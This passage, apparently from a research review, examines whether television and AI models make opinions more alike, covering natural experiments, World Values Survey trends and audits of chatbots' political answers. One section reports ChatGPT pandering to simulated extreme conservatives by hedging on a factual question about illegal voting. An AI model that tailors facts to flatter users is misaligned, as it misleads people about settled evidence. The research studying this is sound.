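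| Mediaset (Durante and colleagues) | Stronger signal in 1985 | About three extra years | Forza Italia's vote up about 0.9 points in 1994 | Lasted until 2008, gone by 2013 |
| Sinclair (Mateen and Romero) | Company bought a local station | From the purchase onward | Republican presidential vote down 1 to 2 points; chance of a Republican House win up 10 to 15 points | Grew over later elections, while Sinclair remained |
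| CNN (Broockman and Kalla) | Payment to watch up to seven hours a week | One month | Some views on current events moved by 5 to 13 points | Mostly faded within two months |
| X (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithmic feed instead of a chronological one | Seven weeks | Some views moved 5 to 7 points in a conservative direction | Unknown after seven weeks; switching the algorithm off had no opposite effect |

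## Whether shared media have made societies more alike

Most studies of broadcasting report how far the average moved in the places a channel reached. Few measure whether different groups or countries ended up closer together. The available evidence suggests that shared media have sometimes narrowed differences within a country, but that countries' values have not become more alike as media spread. Even where the same technology arrived within a few decades, it did not always move people in the same direction.

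### Television and turnout in three countries

Television stations opened at different times across the United States, partly because the government banned new stations during the Second World War and the regulator stopped issuing licences from 1948 to 1952 while it dealt with interference between signals. Gentzkow (2006) used these delays in *Television and Voter Turnout* and estimated that television lowered turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2 percentage points per decade. The estimate for presidential years was about a third as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

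The main estimates come from a two-way fixed effects regression, which can give misleading results when counties get television at different times. A simpler comparison avoids this problem by using only the years before the last counties got television. Between 1944 and 1950, turnout in the earliest television counties fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year relative to turnout in those last counties. This relative decline stopped once the last counties had television too.

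The fall seems to have happened because people replaced newspapers and radio with television, which gave them less political news. In 1952, people in counties with television were 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the election campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. The main national television news programmes lasted 15 minutes until 1963, and Gentzkow notes that the text of a whole bulletin from the 1950s would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. Races for the House of Representatives got little or no coverage. Among people who said they had voted in a House race, those with television were 34 points less likely to be able to name a candidate (plausible range about 13 to 55 points).

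Norway's parliament wanted to avoid this kind of television, so it modelled the state service on the BBC. The service began in 1960, but mountains kept the signal from some communities for two decades. Sørensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, found that the service's arrival raised turnout modestly. A possible explanation comes from interviews with the same people at three successive elections, which showed that political interest rose and that television replaced radio as a source of political information without reducing newspaper subscriptions (BI Norwegian Business School, *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour*, 2017). Turnout also rose in local elections, although the service covered little local politics.

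A later change in Norway makes it unlikely that Norwegians simply respond to television differently from Americans. The government liberalized broadcasting in 1981, and commercial cable spread from place to place. *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that cable lowered turnout in municipal elections and reduced how much political information people got from the media.

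Canada allows a closer comparison because, until 1958, the government licensed only one station in each area. Some areas had a station run by the public broadcaster, the CBC, and others had a private one. Private stations had to carry some of the CBC's national programmes but added local news, which was cheap to make. For every hour of nationally produced news and information in prime time, private stations aired 40 minutes of locally produced material and public stations aired 18. In *From Couch to Poll*, Bühler and Dickens (2024) found that television lowered turnout only in districts with a public station. The version published in 2026, which *National Content, Local Consequences* summarizes, put the fall at 2.1 points.

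Newspaper circulation fell at similar rates in cities with public stations and those with private ones, and private stations carried slightly more entertainment, so neither factor easily explains the difference. Local news is the most likely explanation. But the CBC had first choice of the biggest markets, including Montreal and Toronto, so districts with public stations also differed from those with private ones in other ways. Bühler and Dickens adjust for population density, earnings and other factors, but big cities may have been changing in ways these adjustments miss.

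| Television service | What it carried | What it displaced | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, commercial, 1940s onward | Mostly entertainment, with short national news | Newspapers and radio | Fell, mainly in midterms |
| Canada, public, from 1952 | Entertainment and national news | Newspapers and radio | Fell |
| Canada, private, from 1953 | Entertainment, national news and more local news | Newspapers and radio | No clear change |
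| Norway, state, from 1960 | Serious national programmes | Radio, but not newspapers | Rose slightly |
| Norway, commercial cable, after 1981 | Commercial channels | Some political information from other media | Fell in municipal elections |

These results concern turnout rather than opinion, but they show why a shared technology need not make societies more alike. Norwegians already voted at higher rates than Americans, and television widened that gap. Its effect depended on what people had been reading and hearing before, and on what television offered instead. An assistant that gives the same answers in two countries could likewise have different effects if it replaces a good local newspaper in one and rumours in the other.

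### Closer votes and more obedient politicians in Canada

The Canadian study also measured the polarization of vote shares, which is closer to a measure of spread. Bühler and Dickens found that polarization fell slightly in districts that got television. Neither public nor private television shifted votes toward any party or toward the left or right, so a study of averages would have missed the change. The fall was about the same for both kinds of station, although turnout dropped only with public ones, so the fall does not seem to have happened just because committed partisans stayed at home.

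This result needs more support before anyone relies on it. The 2024 working paper found that television gave incumbents no advantage, but the 2026 version found that the value of incumbency rose by about 11% in districts with public television. The study's secondary findings evidently depend on details of the analysis. Vote shares can also become less polarized because the parties change, even if voters' beliefs do not.

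Politicians seem to have become more alike too. Members of parliament from districts with public television spoke less about their own areas and voted with their party more often than members from districts with private television. The government had wanted public television to build a shared national identity. Public television may have made politics more national while weakening local representation.

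In Norway, voter turnout in remote areas gradually caught up with turnout in the centre. Television may have helped by bringing the same national campaign to both, but many other things also connected them in those decades.

### Government radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda led a genocide that killed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Tutsi. The government that took power afterwards used radio to encourage people to think of themselves as Rwandans instead of as Hutu or Tutsi. Hills and mountains block the signal in some places, and Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, used these differences in reception to study the broadcasts' effects. In their field experiments, ethnicity was less salient to people who had been within reach of the broadcasts, and they trusted members of the other ethnic group more and were more willing to meet them face to face.

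Blouin and Mukand conclude that the change is more than cosmetic. It is hard to be sure, because the Rwandan government controls the media and tries to manage the story of reconciliation. *Is Kagame succeeding at nation-building?* (2018) quotes their acknowledgment of this difficulty. People may behave as they think the authorities want. Fear of the government alone cannot explain why people with better radio reception behaved differently, since everyone lives under the same government, but listeners may also have learned from the radio what the government wanted to hear.

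Even if the change is real, people can trust another group without agreeing with it. Two neighbours may stop caring who is Hutu or Tutsi but still disagree about how the courts should punish the killers. The Rwandan radio case is good evidence that a shared message can weaken a boundary between groups, but much weaker evidence that it can make their opinions more alike.

### West German television in East Germany

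For decades, most East Germans could watch West German television. Distance and terrain kept the signal from a few areas, the best known being around Dresden. If shared media make societies more alike, viewers should have moved toward West German views and turned against the communist government.

In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used surveys that the East German state had kept secret. They found that East Germans who could receive West German television were happier with their lives in the East and supported the communist government more strongly than those who could not. Kern and Hainmueller attribute this to people watching mainly for entertainment, which may have made the dictatorship easier to bear.

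Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern found no evidence that Western television played an important role in mobilizing the 1989 protests, and they warn against broad claims about media and protest in other countries.

On other matters, viewers did come to resemble West Germans. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (2016), Leonardo Bursztyn and Davide Cantoni found that after reunification, East Germans who had been able to watch Western television did not spend more overall, but bought more of the kinds of products heavily advertised on it. Tanja Hennighausen found in 2015 that East Germans who had been able to watch it were also more likely to believe that success in life depends on effort rather than luck. People in areas that had received the broadcasts were less likely to vote for right-wing parties in national elections between 1998 and 2013.

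All these comparisons depend on a few areas without reception. If people around Dresden differed from other East Germans for some other reason, that difference could be mistaken for an effect of television. But if the results are right, the same broadcasts made East Germans more like West Germans in their shopping and their beliefs about success, while also making them more content with the East German government. Convergence on one question therefore doesn't show that people are converging on others.

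### Do heavy viewers think alike?

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the best-known theory of how television makes people more alike. In the 1970s, American television was mainly three networks competing for the same mass audience. Gerbner and his colleagues argued that people who watch a lot of television come to share an outlook, whatever their background. They called this mainstreaming.

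If they were right, differences between groups should be smaller among heavy viewers than among light viewers. Suppose 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives who watch little television support legal abortion. Among heavy viewers, the figures might be 65% and 40%, a gap of 25 points instead of 40.

In *Charting the Mainstream* (1982), Gerbner and his colleagues reported that in American surveys, liberals and conservatives who watched a lot of television differed less from each other on subjects such as race, abortion and homosexuality than those who watched little. This was mostly because the heavy-viewing liberals gave more conservative answers. Heavy viewers were also more likely to call themselves moderates, but they tended to want both more public services and lower taxes, so their views were not simply halfway between left and right.

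The obvious problem is that people choose how much to watch. Heavy viewers are on average older and less educated than light viewers. Older and less educated liberals might well hold more conservative views on abortion anyway, which would narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives among heavy viewers even if television had no effect. In 1980 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the survey data behind Gerbner's earlier claims, and most of the links between viewing and attitudes disappeared once he adjusted for several personal characteristics at the same time.

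Gerbner's group replied that a weak overall link could hide larger changes within groups. They had a point, since opinion can converge without the average moving. But they also argued that television could affect people especially strongly if their lives resembled what they saw on screen, which could widen differences between groups. A theory that allows for both convergence and divergence is hard to refute unless it specifies in advance which groups will converge.

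The links between television viewing and attitudes are also weak. In 1997, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of research on Gerbner's ideas and found an average correlation of about 0.09, which means that differences in viewing account for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers.

The natural experiments give mainstreaming little support. In the Indian villages, cable television changed views least among women without schooling, although they probably started furthest from the views on screen. Fox News seems to have moved Republicans more than Democrats in one study and less in another. These results don't rule out mainstreaming, because both cases involve a new choice of channels, whereas Gerbner described an audience with hardly any choice.

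### Barriers around national cultures

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart expected much less convergence between countries. In *Cosmopolitan Communications* (2009), they argued that several barriers protect national cultures from foreign media. Governments restrict imports or censor the news, and poor people may lack access to the media. Even when a foreign programme gets through, viewers interpret it using values they learned in childhood.

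Norris and Inglehart used the World Values Survey and found that large differences between countries had persisted despite the growth of global media. People who regularly followed the news often had different values from those who did not, but this had not made open, wealthy societies and more closed ones more alike. Audiences also tend to prefer national and regional programmes, even where they can freely watch foreign ones.

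The evidence that the barriers preserve national differences is weak. The differences would also persist without barriers if foreign media had little effect on values. The survey questions cover how people get their news, which reveals little about how much foreign drama they watch. Countries with open media also tend to be richer and more democratic, and wealth and democracy could each affect values directly. People who follow the news, like Gerbner's heavy viewers, may have held different values to begin with.

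East Germany is a useful test because Western television got past the Berlin Wall and the state's censors to viewers who spoke the same language, so several of the usual barriers were missing. As far as the surveys show, viewers still did not adopt West German politics. This fits the idea that people interpret foreign media in their own way, but it suggests that trade restrictions and censorship may matter less than Norris and Inglehart thought. The later findings on shopping and beliefs suggest the opposite, since they show some Western influence.

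### Four decades of the World Values Survey

If global media were a strong force for convergence, countries' values should have moved closer together since the early 1980s, as satellite television and then the internet spread. The World Values Survey can show whether they did, because it included the same 40 questions about values in all seven waves between 1981 and 2022. Seventy-six countries took part at least twice, with more than 400,000 respondents.

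The calculation puts every question on a scale from 0 to 1, averages the answers in each country, and finds the standard deviation of those averages in each wave. If the standard deviation rises from one wave to the next, countries are moving apart on that question. The standard deviation measures only variation between countries, so it does not change when people within a country become more or less divided around the same average.

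Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on personal freedom and obedience. The standard deviation of country averages rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience. For example, in each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

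Some countries diverged while moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both averages rose by about half, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. On the questions on which countries diverged most, averages rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed fairly stable in Asia and Africa.

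The largest percentages probably exaggerate the change. Only about 11 countries took part in the first wave, compared with more than 50 in the last, and adding more varied countries can raise the standard deviation even if no country changes its views. A comparison of the same 33 countries in each decade avoids this problem and still shows divergence, though it is small when averaged across all 40 questions. These countries were on average about 0.01 further from the global median in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no further increase in the 2010s.

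Neighbouring countries became relatively more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled between the first wave and the last. Shared regional media might have contributed, but so might trade, migration and common political institutions. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend.

These results count strongly against the idea that global media make all countries' values converge regardless of what else is happening, but they do not rule out some converging effect. Suppose the gap between two countries grew from 20 to 30 points over four decades. If it would have grown to 35 without shared media, then the media reduced its growth by 5 points. The trend alone is not enough to tell whether this happened, because nobody knows how much the gap would have grown without shared media.

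Global media might have caused some of the divergence. If people in rich countries used these media more than people elsewhere, their views could have moved further in the same direction. Governments elsewhere might have responded to Western films and news by promoting national traditions. In the survey data, though, a country's wealth predicted how distinctive its values were, while its general level of globalization did not. In Europe, wealthier countries had more distinctive values, but there was no clear link in Asia or Africa.

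Most of the divergence had happened by the late 2000s. It then slowed as smartphones and social media spread around the world. But Western countries also had less room left to change on questions such as divorce, which most of their people already accepted, so the new technology may not have contributed to the slowdown.

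## Whether assistants give everyone the same answers

As with national assistants, an assistant brings two people's opinions closer only if its answers to them differ less than their opinions do. In terms of the pull:

fall in the gap = pull × (gap between opinions − gap between answers)

If users move 5% of the way toward the answer they get, two users at 30 and 70 end up 38 points apart when they get the same answer, and 38.5 points apart when their answers differ by 10 points. The same formula works for the average opinions of two parties or two countries. Researchers audit assistants by putting the same questions to many models, in several languages, or on behalf of invented users. Most of these audits measure how much the answers differ, but few compare that with how much the readers' own opinions differ.

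### Rival assistants make the same arguments

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by human writers with essays by models from five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax). Its main source was 195 New York Times debates, each with several short pieces by invited contributors. An argument counted as unique if no other essay in a small sample from the same group made substantially the same one. Of the humans' main arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with only 3.4% of the models'.

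In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote about advertising, religious ritual or the futility of trying to control suburban life.

Newspaper editors tend to invite people who will disagree, so the human figure probably overstates how varied ordinary people's arguments are. But this doesn't explain why models from five companies agree so closely with one another. Users can get more variety by asking for it, up to a point. When Kim and colleagues told the models to vary their arguments as widely as possible, a typical model produced about half of the humans' distinct main arguments. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but 68% of those that only one person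 had made.

Models also make a narrower range of claims than web search results do. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 systems and split the answers into about 70 million claims. Their measure of diversity is roughly the number of distinct claims, adjusted for how often each one appears. For example, a model that makes two claims equally often scores 2, but the score falls to about 1.4 if it makes one of them 90% of the time. The top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 2,621, about 16% lower.

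The gap is narrowing, since newer models in most families give more diverse answers than older ones, and letting a model draw on web pages increases the diversity further. Few people would read 40 search results or ask the same question in 200 ways, so the comparison describes what a whole population might come across rather than what one person would learn in one session.

### Similar positions, except for Grok

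People can use the same arguments and facts and still take opposite sides, so the positions in the answers matter too. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) analyses 148,302 Swedish texts collected from six models before Sweden's election in September 2026. The prompts combined 107 political proposals, mostly from popular voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as opinion pieces, speeches and social media posts. Another model rated how strongly each text supported or opposed the proposal, from −2 to 2.

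Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles across the issues. Their average correlations with the other models ranged from 0.79 to 0.82, compared with 0.77 for GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, and 0.63 for Grok. GPT mostly wrote balanced texts, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged 1.2 and the other five about 0. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.5 and the others 0.8.

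Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) found that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another, and concluded that the models usually end up near the middle of Swedish politics. They may not be moderate, though, because they tended to support whatever proposal they were given, and a model that does this can end up about equally far from every party without holding a moderate view on anything. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.8 both on introducing a third legal gender and on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which goes in the opposite direction. The prompts may be partly responsible for this support, since the study's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

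An average can also hide strong positions on particular issues. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models leaned only slightly overall because their extreme views on different topics partly cancelled out. Someone who asks such a model only about immigration gets its view on that issue, which may be much more extreme than its average.

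The Economist's 2026 test of 25 models found larger differences between suppliers. It used their answers to the World Values Survey questionnaire to place them on two scales: traditional to secular, and survival (which stresses collective basic needs) to self-expression. According to a summary by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, most models were on the self-expression side but far apart. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were almost identical, whereas R1 and a later DeepSeek model were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular scale. Grok was again an outlier, on the traditional side.

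Differences between suppliers do little to prevent convergence unless people choose assistants that share their views. Suppose half of a population uses an assistant at 60 and the other half uses one at 80, regardless of their own opinions. With a pull of 0.05, the standard deviation falls from 20 to 19.01, almost the same as if everyone used one assistant at 70. If everyone above the average used the assistant at 80 and everyone below it used the one at 60, the standard deviation would still fall to about 19.4 (assuming opinions follow a bell curve). Differences between suppliers therefore matter less than the finding that most models are on the same side of the map, well away from the populations of most countries.

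### The same model in different languages

A model can give people in two countries different answers because they write in different languages. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourable it seemed towards the political figure. The descriptions came from ordinary requests, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", so they should resemble what users see.

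Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models prompted in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models prompted in English did, and described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favourably. The language mattered as well as the maker's country, since the same model gave different assessments in different languages.

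The country a model comes from seems to matter less on other subjects. DeepSeek's texts about Swedish politics closely resembled those of Claude and Gemini. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four leading models, found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly. Buyl and colleagues tested models from late 2024, so some may have changed since.

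In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's answers in a language with the opinions of people who speak it, as the formula requires. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how far acts such as divorce, bribery and political violence can be justified. They asked the questions in the languages that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had used in each country.

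The model's answers varied by language, but they generally differed less between Western countries and the rest than survey responses did. The model almost totally condemned bribery and cheating on taxes in every language. Its answers on divorce, abortion and homosexuality clustered around typical Western levels. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's opinions do. An assistant like this could bring Western and other countries closer together on divorce, even though its answers depend on the language, and push countries apart on political violence. The evidence for both effects is limited, because it comes from one small model that is no longer current.

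Other audits differ on how much language matters. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the one that was further left (or more libertarian) in English was no longer so in Spanish or French, though some of these pairs had very close scores in English. The pattern held with new translations, but the wording affected the size of some shifts and occasionally their direction.

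Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe two studies that differ on how much a model's positions change with the language used. Helwe and colleagues tested 15 models in 33 languages and found that changing the language moved a model's position about two and a half times as far as assigning it a different nationality. Weeber and colleagues used 239 statements from voter guides in five Western European languages and found hardly any differences. Speakers of those languages live in fairly similar societies, which may partly explain this.

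### The same model with different users

Assistants can also adapt to what a user has told them. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested whether this cancels out the moderating influence he expects from chatbots. According to Hvylya, simulated users discussed 61 topics from an American election survey with each chatbot. Half of these users had political profiles based on real Americans' beliefs, and the other half gave no sign of their politics.

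Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left. All four moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions, even when they had information about the user's politics. If real users responded the same way, each assistant would reduce disagreement, although Grok would shift average opinion in the opposite direction from the others.

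In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) found more tailoring of answers to the user. They had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American, from a right-wing populist to a left-wing activist, and argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics.

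After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election, ChatGPT flatly said no in over 85% of its answers to centrists and liberals, but in only 60 to 70% of its answers to the most extreme conservatives. In its other answers to conservatives, it typically hedged by acknowledging "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. Its explanation of global warming and its answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good hardly varied. Assistants seem to tailor their answers most where they can hedge without contradicting a scientific consensus.

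The two tests conflict less than they seem to. Burn-Murdoch looked for movement toward the centre, whereas Bisbee and colleagues told their simulated users to win the chatbot over, and most of those users kept their positions. An assistant can also make opinion more alike while tailoring its answers. ChatGPT's rate of flat denials differed by about 20 points between extreme conservatives and everyone else. If those groups' beliefs about illegal voting differ by more than that, the answers could bring them closer.

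Language models played the users in both tests, as they did in Grisold and Schneider's group discussions. The models' instructions and training largely determined how readily they changed position, so these tests can show how an assistant responds to someone who writes in a certain way, but not how much a real person's views would change. Simulated users also reveal their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit on tailoring.

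An assistant with a memory may not need such clear hints, because it can draw on what a user said earlier. Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil found that models tend to mirror a user's political views once they have information about those views, La Banca reports.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits put different tasks to the models, on behalf of different users and in different languages.

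| Audit | Task | What the model knew about the user | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (main comparison) | Write an essay on a debate | Nothing | English |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write various texts about a proposal | Nothing | Swedish |
| Buyl and colleagues | Describe a political figure | Nothing | Six languages |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Respond to 62 political statements | Nothing | English, Spanish, French |
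| Vicario and colleagues | Rate acts from 1 to 10 | Nothing | Languages of the surveyed countries |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Hold a political argument | What the user had said in the conversation | English |

Questionnaires bring out positions that users might never see. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), in *AI Values Dashboard*, make models choose between two people, companies or countries at a time, over thousands of pairs, and build rankings from the choices. A model must pick one country over another even if it would normally describe both without taking sides. In the Swedish study, by contrast, GPT produced mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Forced choices can therefore make models seem more different than most users would find them.

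Most audits also question the model through the developer's programming interface, without the product's memory and standing instructions. This probably makes answers to different users look more alike than they are. Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that his team had tested the models in isolation and that a regular user's history could make a difference.

Ratings of the answers also depend on who grades them. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude and GPT-5 graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Human readers may notice things that both AI graders miss. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models.

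### What developers and governments want

Developers mostly say they want neutrality, but a neutral assistant can still give everyone the same answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. A model loses marks on its test for writing a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other, and two recent Claude models scored 95% and 96%. Fortune (2025) reports that in an earlier round of Anthropic's testing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

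These scores measure whether a model treats opposing requests alike, not whether it agrees with other models. Grok 4 scored about as well as Gemini, yet a later version of Grok differed sharply from Gemini in the Swedish study. If every assistant became perfectly even-handed, people everywhere might get the same arguments on each side.

Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that OpenAI has released a study meant to show that its models are not ideologically biased, and that Elon Musk has vowed to make Grok "politically neutral". But Moa Johansson, a researcher on the Swedish study, says Musk has also said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. These two aims conflict unless one considers Musk's views neutral. Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study of political figures, told PsyPost that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved" (Dolan (2026), in *AI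 models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

Some governments set requirements for what models say. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. The order applies only to government purchases, but a company might prefer to adjust one model for everyone rather than maintain two.

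Such rules would tend to make assistants more alike within each country and less alike between the two. The Chinese models' treatment of dissidents fits China's rules, but training on text written in China could produce the same slant even without the rules, and the audits cannot separate the two causes.

### Where the answers are most alike

The evidence that assistants give similar answers is strongest for people in the same country who use the same language and reveal little about themselves. Most of the leading assistants are likely to give them similar arguments, and often similar positions. Answers vary more when assistants tailor them to the user, especially on partisan questions without a settled scientific answer, but no audit has found that assistants' answers differ as much as their users' opinions do.

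It is well established that assistants from different companies give similar arguments, but less well established that they express similar values. Grok differs most clearly from the others, and its effect on the convergence of opinion depends on whether conservatives come to prefer it.

It is least certain whether assistants give the same answers in different countries. On personal morality, their answers to people in different countries may well differ less than those people's own opinions do, though the best direct comparison covers only one small model. On political leaders and dissidents, Chinese and American assistants clearly give different answers. If assistants do make opinion more alike across countries, they are more likely to do so on personal moral questions such as divorce than on political ones such as Hong Kong.

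## What assistants do to political writing and its writers

People also use assistants to write petitions, posts and letters. If the assistants' drafts are alike, what people publish may become more alike. Writers may also come to believe what an assistant helped them write. The best evidence on published texts comes from a petition website, while the evidence on beliefs comes from experiments with deliberately slanted tools.

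### A staggered launch on Change.org

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. The company tested it on some users from April, then launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October, eleven weeks before launching it in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this delay for a difference-in-differences comparison in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*.

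The researchers collected 1,517,433 petitions from 2022 to 2024. The main comparison uses 279,131 English-language petitions from the four countries. People posted 237,020 of these in the 65 weeks before testing began and 42,111 in the 11 weeks when only Australians lacked the tool. The researchers left out the months of testing because they could not tell which users had access.

Corpus and colleagues found no significant differences between Australia and the other three countries in how length, vocabulary, reading level, signatures and comments had been changing before testing began. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends were too different, so the researchers used them only in a secondary analysis, which gave similar results. The gap in style began to close in late December, when Australians got the tool, which is also reassuring.

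To measure similarity, the researchers used another OpenAI model to turn each petition into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They treated each list as an arrow and calculated the similarity of two petitions as the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They scored every pair of petitions posted in the same country in the same week, then averaged the scores.

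Before the tool, the average similarity was 0.240. Access to the tool raised it by 0.056, or 23%, with a plausible range of 0.049 to 0.063. From a starting length of 110 words, the median petition grew by about 54 words, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles. The mix of topics hardly changed, so people do not seem to have petitioned about a narrower range of causes.

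Corpus and colleagues added the similarity analysis after registering their plan, and their formal check of earlier trends does not cover it. Another weakness is that Australia is the only comparison country, so unusual events there could distort the result. For example, Australia held a referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament in the second of the eleven weeks, though a burst of petitions about one subject would have made Australian petitions more alike and hidden part of the tool's effect.

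The estimate is probably also too low because it measures access rather than use. In the last of the eleven weeks, the researchers' classifier labelled 68% of petitions as AI-generated in the three countries with the tool, and 28% in Australia. Some of the labels may be wrong, but some Australians were probably using ChatGPT or a similar assistant. The comparison is therefore between places with more AI writing and places with less, rather than none.

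The tool did not help petitions succeed, although independent raters judged petitions from after its launch to be better written and more persuasive. Before the launch, 39% of petitions reached ten signatures and 35% got a comment within 30 days. Access to the tool lowered the share with a comment by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may feel less attached to a petition they barely wrote, and so share it less with friends.

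The petitions became more alike, but the study did not measure anyone's opinions. The similarity score would not reliably show a change in people's positions, since petitions for and against the same cycle lane share a subject and perhaps most of their vocabulary. The researchers compared only petitions from the same country, so the rise in similarity is not evidence of convergence between countries. American spelling and vocabulary did become more common after the tool arrived, which is weak evidence of such convergence.

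### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, directly tested whether AI makes writing from different cultures more alike. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all lifelong residents of their own country, and gave a random subset autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

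The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less. Similarity rose by 0.44 standard deviations between the countries, compared with 0.26 among Indians and 0.33 among Americans, so the gap between the countries probably narrowed.

A simple classifier was also worse at telling the two groups apart when they wrote with AI. Its accuracy in identifying the writer's country fell from 91% to 84%. For the emails, which contain few clues such as dishes or festivals, it fell from 83% to 60%, not much better than guessing.

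Indians shifted toward American styles of writing more than Americans shifted toward Indian ones. The model's suggestions help explain why. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions, but the model still affected how they described Indian culture. One participant writing without AI described making biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and serving it with date chutney, while another writing with AI praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

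The samples were small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the same few people wrote them, so the results are less certain than they look. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about their values but used it only to confirm that the two groups differed. An Indian who leaves the goddess Lakshmi out of an essay on Diwali may still worship her, so a change in what people write doesn't show that their beliefs have changed.

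### More uniform writers who seem more extreme

Writing can become more uniform while the opinions in it seem more extreme. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph, based on the original, the writer's notes or just a rating of how much the writer agreed with the proposal. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people then rated both versions without knowing which was which.

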